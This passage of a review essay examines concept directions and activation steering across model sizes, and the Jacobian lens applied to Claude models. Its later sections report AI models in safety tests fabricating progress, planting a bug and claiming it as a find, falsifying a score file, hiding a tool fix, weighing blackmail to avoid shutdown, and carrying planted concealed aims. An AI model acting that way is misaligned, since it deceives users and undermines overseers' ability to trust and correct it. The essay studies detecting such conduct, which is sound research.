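Other studies are inconclusive. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which the effect of one steering method varied non-linearly with model size. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on text of up to 256 tokens, using four concepts, including toxicity and sycophancy, and four ways of learning a direction. The researchers report that steering consistently worked better in the smaller model. Their test is more relevant to ordinary use than a multiple-choice test, but they did not scale the push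 to the size of the activation either.

### The number of concept examples

Deshpande and colleagues used 128 pairs of examples in both models. This simplifies the comparison but may put the larger model at a disadvantage, because larger models usually have more dimensions. In the worst case, where the noise is equal in every dimension and the group means are 5 standard deviations apart, a direction estimated from 128 examples per group has a cosine of 0.53 with the true direction in 4,096 dimensions and 0.40 in 8,192. The larger model would then seem harder to steer only because the researchers had estimated its direction less accurately. The difference in accuracy is probably smaller in real activations, where the noise is less evenly spread.

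Davarmanesh and colleagues' new way of labelling examples helped on Llama 3.1 70B only after they tripled the training data, which hints that larger models may need more examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses pairs of contrasting examples to choose which parts of the activation to change. On Gemma 2 9B, 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000. The method also improved the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on three tests by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, but the study did not vary the number of pairs for that model. A proper test would vary both model size and the number of examples.

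### Narrow and broad training data

A small model trained on little text may lack a concept direction because the concept rarely appeared in that text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined this for 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. The study used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

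For each relation, they used eight examples to build a linear map from the activation for a subject, such as "France", to the activation from which the model predicts the answer, "Paris". They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model switched to the intended new answer. They also searched the training text for passages that mentioned both the subject and its answer.

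The success rate of these edits correlated with the number of shared mentions, with a coefficient of 0.82. Relations whose subjects and answers appeared together often enough nearly always had a success rate above 90 per cent. The threshold was about 1,000 shared mentions for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and found that the threshold hardly changed between stages. Relations that passed it early in training already had good linear maps at that stage.

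More training data may therefore let a model represent rarer facts linearly, and a larger model may need fewer mentions, though three models are too few to establish the effect of size. The evidence on frequency is also correlational, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Linear maps for relations also differ from concept directions, and mentions of an abstract concept like politeness are much harder to count than mentions of a named place like Paris. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer that a frontier model lacks a concept direction just because a small model does.

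*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of simple objects and varied how much the colours or sizes differed between classes. The greater the difference, the fewer training steps the model needed to learn to control that property in new combinations. Because the study changed the training data directly, it is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across facts. However, it measured how fast models learned concepts and did not test whether a direction could explain a picture.

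Comparisons by size are harder to interpret for image generators. The distance measure that Zeng and colleagues developed depended more on the prompt's wording in SDXL than in the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so size may not explain the result.

None of the size comparisons above tests TCAV. Kim and colleagues varied the reliability of the captions in their training images, and the TCAV scores for cucumbers changed accordingly, but their networks were classifiers. The Pythia models would suit a test across model sizes. An analyst could learn directions from the same sentences in every model, compute the sensitivity of the same log-odds to those directions, and check whether the signs agree across sizes.

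### Predicting a large model from a small one

An analyst who can run only a few experiments on a large model might first screen concepts on a small one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested this with 23 concepts. Accessibility measured in Qwen 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the effect of steering in Llama 8B and 0.88 with the effect in Qwen 7B. Accessibility measured in the larger models themselves had only slightly higher correlations, 0.91 and 0.90.

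These high correlations come partly from concepts with almost no accessibility that can hardly be steered. When the study excluded such concepts from comparisons within a single model, the correlation stayed at 0.84 for Llama 8B but fell to 0.50 for Pythia 2.8B. A small model seems useful for ruling concepts out, but less reliable for ranking the rest. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters.

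### Moving the direction itself

A direction from a small model can't be added to a larger one as it stands, because their activations usually have different numbers of dimensions. One solution is to run the same text through both models and fit a linear map between their activations:

*h*(large) ≈ *M* · *h*(small) + *b*

If *Mx* + *b* maps the small model's activations to the large model's, a concept direction *v* maps to *Mv*, because a direction is a difference between two activations and the offset *b* cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes using small models to steer large ones, includes *b* in its formula anyway. This adds the same vector to every concept direction, whether or not that vector is related to the concept.

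In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted the map between models without running any text. They used the fixed vectors each model uses to compute its words' logits, because the angles between these vectors are similar across many models of the same family. They then used the map to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, on behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. The similarity was weaker in the Gemma 2 family, so the method may not work equally well for all model families.

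Success can also depend on the concept. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions that change the language of the answer from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as one learned in the larger model, but for others it hardly worked, so an average over all the languages would hide this difference.

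Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between model families rather than model sizes, using their three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their advantage over guessing. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. If a transferred probe detects a concept in a new model, that is therefore weak evidence that a transferred direction will steer the model.

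### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) transferred a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a model that reasons in writing continue with a solution instead of stopping to doubt it. The two largest models use only about 3 and 22 billion of their parameters, respectively, for each token.

To build the direction, Vitenko trained one network to describe the small model's activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to write something like "Wait", and edited each description to predict that the solution would continue. The direction is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals. Vitenko added it at paragraph breaks, choosing the strength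 separately for each model.

| Model | Push, relative to activation | Tokens saved, 400 ordinary problems | Accuracy change | Tokens saved, 128 hard problems | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 points | 11.1% | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 points | 11.6% | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 points | 22.5% | −5.6 points |

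Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the reduction in length was not just a result of disturbing the models. This is good evidence that a direction found in a small model can have a similar effect in one with over a hundred times as many parameters.

The savings in the table are similar partly because Vitenko chose each larger model's steering strength to bring its saving on practice problems as close as possible to the small model's, provided accuracy held up. They therefore don't show that steering works equally well at every size. The small losses of accuracy on ordinary problems are also less reassuring than they look, because the larger models solved about 98 to 99 per cent of these problems without steering. Every model lost accuracy on the hard problems.

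Vitenko also tested a simpler direction, the difference between mean activations before normal paragraphs and before paragraphs that start with "Wait". In the 8-billion-parameter model, this direction reduced token use by 26.7 per cent when learned in the model itself and by 22.0 per cent, about four fifths as much, when transferred from the small model.

The descriptions carried over much less well. Vitenko mapped activations from the larger models into the small model's space, had the small model's network describe them, and rebuilt the activations from the descriptions. The rebuilt activations captured 63 per cent of the variance in the small model, but only 33 per cent in the 8B model and 39 per cent in the 30B model. The maps alone kept 58 and 69 per cent, so most of the loss came from the descriptions. Vitenko did not test the descriptions on the largest model.

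To test whether the descriptions revealed anything specific to the larger model, Vitenko used passages where the two models were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt. Differences between their descriptions were only weakly related to this difference in likelihood, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. The descriptions were mostly about the shared text. Someone could therefore use the small model's direction to shorten the large model's reasoning but learn very little from the small model about why the large one was about to express doubt.

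## What has been shown on frontier models?

The 235-billion-parameter model in Vitenko's experiments has open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download it and record or change its activations. Most frontier models are closed. Outsiders can prompt them, read the replies and sometimes see the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, but they can't obtain activations or gradients. An analyst can still test whether replacing "nurse" with "pilot" in a prompt makes "she" less common in the replies, but can't learn a nursing direction, compute the model's sensitivity to it or steer with it.

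This also limits how far outsiders can check what a developer publishes about its own model. On open models, results changed when researchers used other examples, another layer or a neighbouring token. Only the developer of a closed model, or someone it gives access to, can test whether a result holds under such changes. Anthropic has published several studies of concept directions in its Claude models, but readers without that access cannot verify much of what the studies report.

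### From discovered features to chosen emotions

Sparse autoencoders had worked on small transformers, but in 2024 it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Steering with the features changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their apparent meanings.

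A feature that responds to a concept in both a French sentence and a picture is unlikely to be detecting one particular word. The study therefore showed that the method could find fairly abstract concepts in a large model. The usual objections to sparse autoencoders still apply, such as that the names given to features can be misleading and that some of the model's activity is left unexplained.

Two years later, Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), starting from concepts they had chosen themselves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, summarises the findings. The researchers learned emotion directions from third-person stories, and these overlapped with directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking in a conversation. Related emotions had similar directions.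 The two main axes along which the directions varied roughly matched valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated it is). According to the philosophical paper, steering along the directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

The overlap is useful evidence that the directions represent emotions. If a direction learned from stories about frightened characters represented scary plots instead of fear, it would have little reason to match a direction for a speaker's fear. The arrangement by valence and arousal is weaker evidence, because a model might learn it just from which emotion words occur in similar texts. The steering results do not show how much the emotion directions contribute to ordinary replies.

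Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" without claiming that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that even the functional claim goes too far, because emotions in biological systems reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's representations only modulate its output. The objection is more about what to call the directions than about whether they have an effect. But the name matters in an explanation, since "the model was desperate" suggests much more than "this direction was active".

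### A direction for every word

The emotion study needed someone to choose the concepts and supply examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoided both by computing a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. It mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

The researchers measured how a small change to an activation in an earlier layer would change the final activations, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these rates of change over 1,000 prompts that resembled ordinary training text:

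*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(earlier layer)

*v*(token) = *J*ᵀ γ(token)

As before, γ(token) is the fixed vector that gives the token's logit. The dot product of an activation with *v*(token) estimates how strongly that activation disposes the model to say the token, now or later. Sorting all the tokens by this score gives a ranked list of words for any activation. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

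Apart from the final rescaling, *v*(token) is the average gradient of the token's logit. TCAV learns a direction from examples and then compares it with the gradient, whereas the J-lens uses the average gradient as the direction. The average sensitivity of the "spider" logit to the "spider" direction is therefore *v* · *v*, which is always positive. As expected, adding the "spider" direction tends to make a model say "spider", so the informative tests are those that measure the effect on other words.

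In one such test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens lists for the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If an activation contains 3 units of the first direction and 0.5 of the second, the exchange gives

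*h*′ = *h* − 2.5 *v*(spider) + 2.5 *v*(ant)

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This intervention comes closer to explaining the original answer than ordinary steering does, because it replaces an amount the model itself had computed.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 questions with a known unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Damaging the activation would rarely produce that particular answer, so this is strong evidence that the models used these directions. But with 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, so the lower figure for Haiku could be due to chance.

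The "spider" direction might also have worked only because it contained some of the "8" direction. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swapping the unspoken step worked about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point.

Swapping one word's direction for another's should also change the answers to different questions about the same thing. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's direction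 was only weakly present, so the model may represent small numbers in some other form.

### Which part of a concept direction does the work?

Gurnee and colleagues also learned directions from examples, which is the more usual method. For a concept such as "soccer", they took the activation after the prompt "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each direction into two parts, a combination of a few J-lens directions and the remainder, and tested each separately.

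In the first test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. An exchange succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. The second test used 90 questions that each involved an unspoken step. The direction for each step was an average over several prompts that implied it. An exchange succeeded in this test only if the new answer became the most likely one.

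| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the learned direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the learned direction | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the J-lens part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of the direction learned from examples. If that is its share of the squared length, it lies about 75 degrees from the full direction (a cosine of about 0.25). The rest of the direction had almost no effect on what the model named, even when the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length. Shafran and Geva similarly found that the outputs of smaller open models were sensitive to only a small share of the directions in the residual stream.

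The naming test favours the J-lens part because J-lens directions are average gradients of the words' own logits. The second test is fairer, since the "spider" direction was not built to promote the answer "8". The remainder had some effect in that test, but that effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the J-lens amounts fixed. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to rebuild the concept in J-lens form.

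### Readable but unused

The same study gives a clear example of a concept that can be read from a model's activations but does not affect its output on a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight such passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often whether or not the replacement changed the output.

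Conversely, a model can use a number that does not appear in the list. To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line, yet no numbers appeared in the lists while Sonnet 4.5 did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

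Whether a concept matters can depend on how the model has to use it. A model's sensitivity to politeness, measured while it answers questions about politeness, may be a poor guide to how it writes a polite letter.

The J-lens directions also cover only a small part of what the model computes. About 25 are noticeably active at a time, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest at every position, across most of the relevant layers, the model failed nearly all the questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

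Gurnee and colleagues list further limits. The basic method has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens. They also can't predict which tasks depend on J-lens directions, or say how the results change with model size. Newer models have since surpassed all the Claude models they studied.

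### Reading the lists in safety tests

The system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes a test in which the model searched for news about interpretability research. It received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these out and reported progress it had made up. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find out whether the model had recognised the results as fake. It probably had, because the J-lens lists contained many words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while it was reading them. The lists alone can't establish that the model left the results out for this reason.

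They also examined transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a piece of software, planted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lists as the model wrote "add", before its own text contained any word related to deception. In another, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that produced them, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. The misconduct is visible in both transcripts, but the lists add some evidence that the model represented what it was doing as deceptive.

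A third transcript shows how easily such a list can be misread. Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling the user. The word "hiding" appeared in the lists before the wrong output arrived, so it can't have referred to the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues attribute its appearance to the instructions, which described the model's use of tools as private.

Words can also appear in J-lens lists because they are related to something in the text. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", the first animal in a list, its J-lens lists included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". This makes it hard to interpret the lists from a well-known test in which the model, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Those lists included "leverage" and "threatening", but also "assassination" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues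 take them as a sign that the model was considering coercion, but some of the words may have appeared only because they are related to "threat".

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. An active "fear" direction therefore does not show that the model represents itself as afraid.

In the blackmail test, the lists also contained words such as "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words from the activations and ran each of six versions of the test 30 times. The model's written reasoning described the situation as a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

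A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and it agrees with earlier findings that models behave better when they recognise a test. It also indicates how far the model's good behaviour depends on knowing that someone is testing it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Here it depended on that only partly, since the model still refrained from blackmail in 93 per cent of the runs. However, the researchers picked the 28 words from lists for the same six prompts and compared the result with the unaltered model. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how much of the increase came from general damage.

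### Models with planted faults

The J-lens is easier to judge on models whose faults researchers planted. One such model had been trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly preferred it. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the planted aim. The logit lens, an older method that skips the remaining layers, found neither word in the model with the planted aim.

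These are good results, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not know them would have to notice "reward" in a list of mostly words such as "AI", "chat" and "assistant".

A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common at the start of its replies and almost absent in a normal model. But they were already common in an earlier version that had only trained on documents describing such cheats, before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. So the words may partly reflect what a model has read about, not only what it is inclined to do.

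Gurnee and colleagues tried to train concepts into Haiku 4.5. They interrupted 10,000 tasks to ask the model a question, such as what the most honest course of action would be, and trained it to reply with a reflection on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

In 27 test cases, an agent had to report on its progress after planting a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The original model is a good control because general damage from the removal should have affected both models.

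The second test used 100 role-plays with a hidden order in the instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions from the trained model raised it to 0.23. But removing them from the original model also raised its score, to 0.48. The gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25, so the removed concepts account for about a quarter of the improvement, compared with about five sixths in the first test. In both tests, the researchers chose words that had become more active on that test's own prompts.

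### What outsiders can check

The evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses word-like directions for unspoken steps is strong, because the exchanges produced specific answers that the researchers could predict. The evidence that the lists reveal a model's intentions is much weaker, because it consists largely of selected transcripts, which do not show how often "fake" or "hiding" appears when a model behaves well. Gurnee and colleagues say that monitoring the lists would not detect every dangerous plan, since a well-practised behaviour might not use J-lens directions.

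Outsiders can repeat the method on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and the website Neuronpedia shows J-lens lists for open models. Success on these models would support the method but could not confirm the percentages for Claude.

Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The study takes its title from a theory they helped develop, in which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it at once. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, while the company was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Such exchanges can expose a weak argument or prompt a new experiment, but they do not replace independent replication.

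Outside researchers also lack access to the weights of closed image and video generators. Shabalin and colleagues could study FLUX.1 Schnell because its weights are open. The J-lens does not transfer directly to image and video generators because they output pixels and have no vocabulary to supply the concept names. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models that can also generate images may develop visual counterparts to their word directions, but have not tested this.

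Outsiders could run a useful check on a closed model without having its weights. They could send the developer sets of example sentences, test prompts and an output to measure, and receive only the resulting sensitivities. Some of the sets would contain random sentences, and only the outsiders would know which, so they could see whether the real concepts had larger effects than the random sets. For the J-lens, they could fix the list of suspicious words in advance and supply a mixture of honest and dishonest transcripts, so the developer would have to report false alarms as well as successes.
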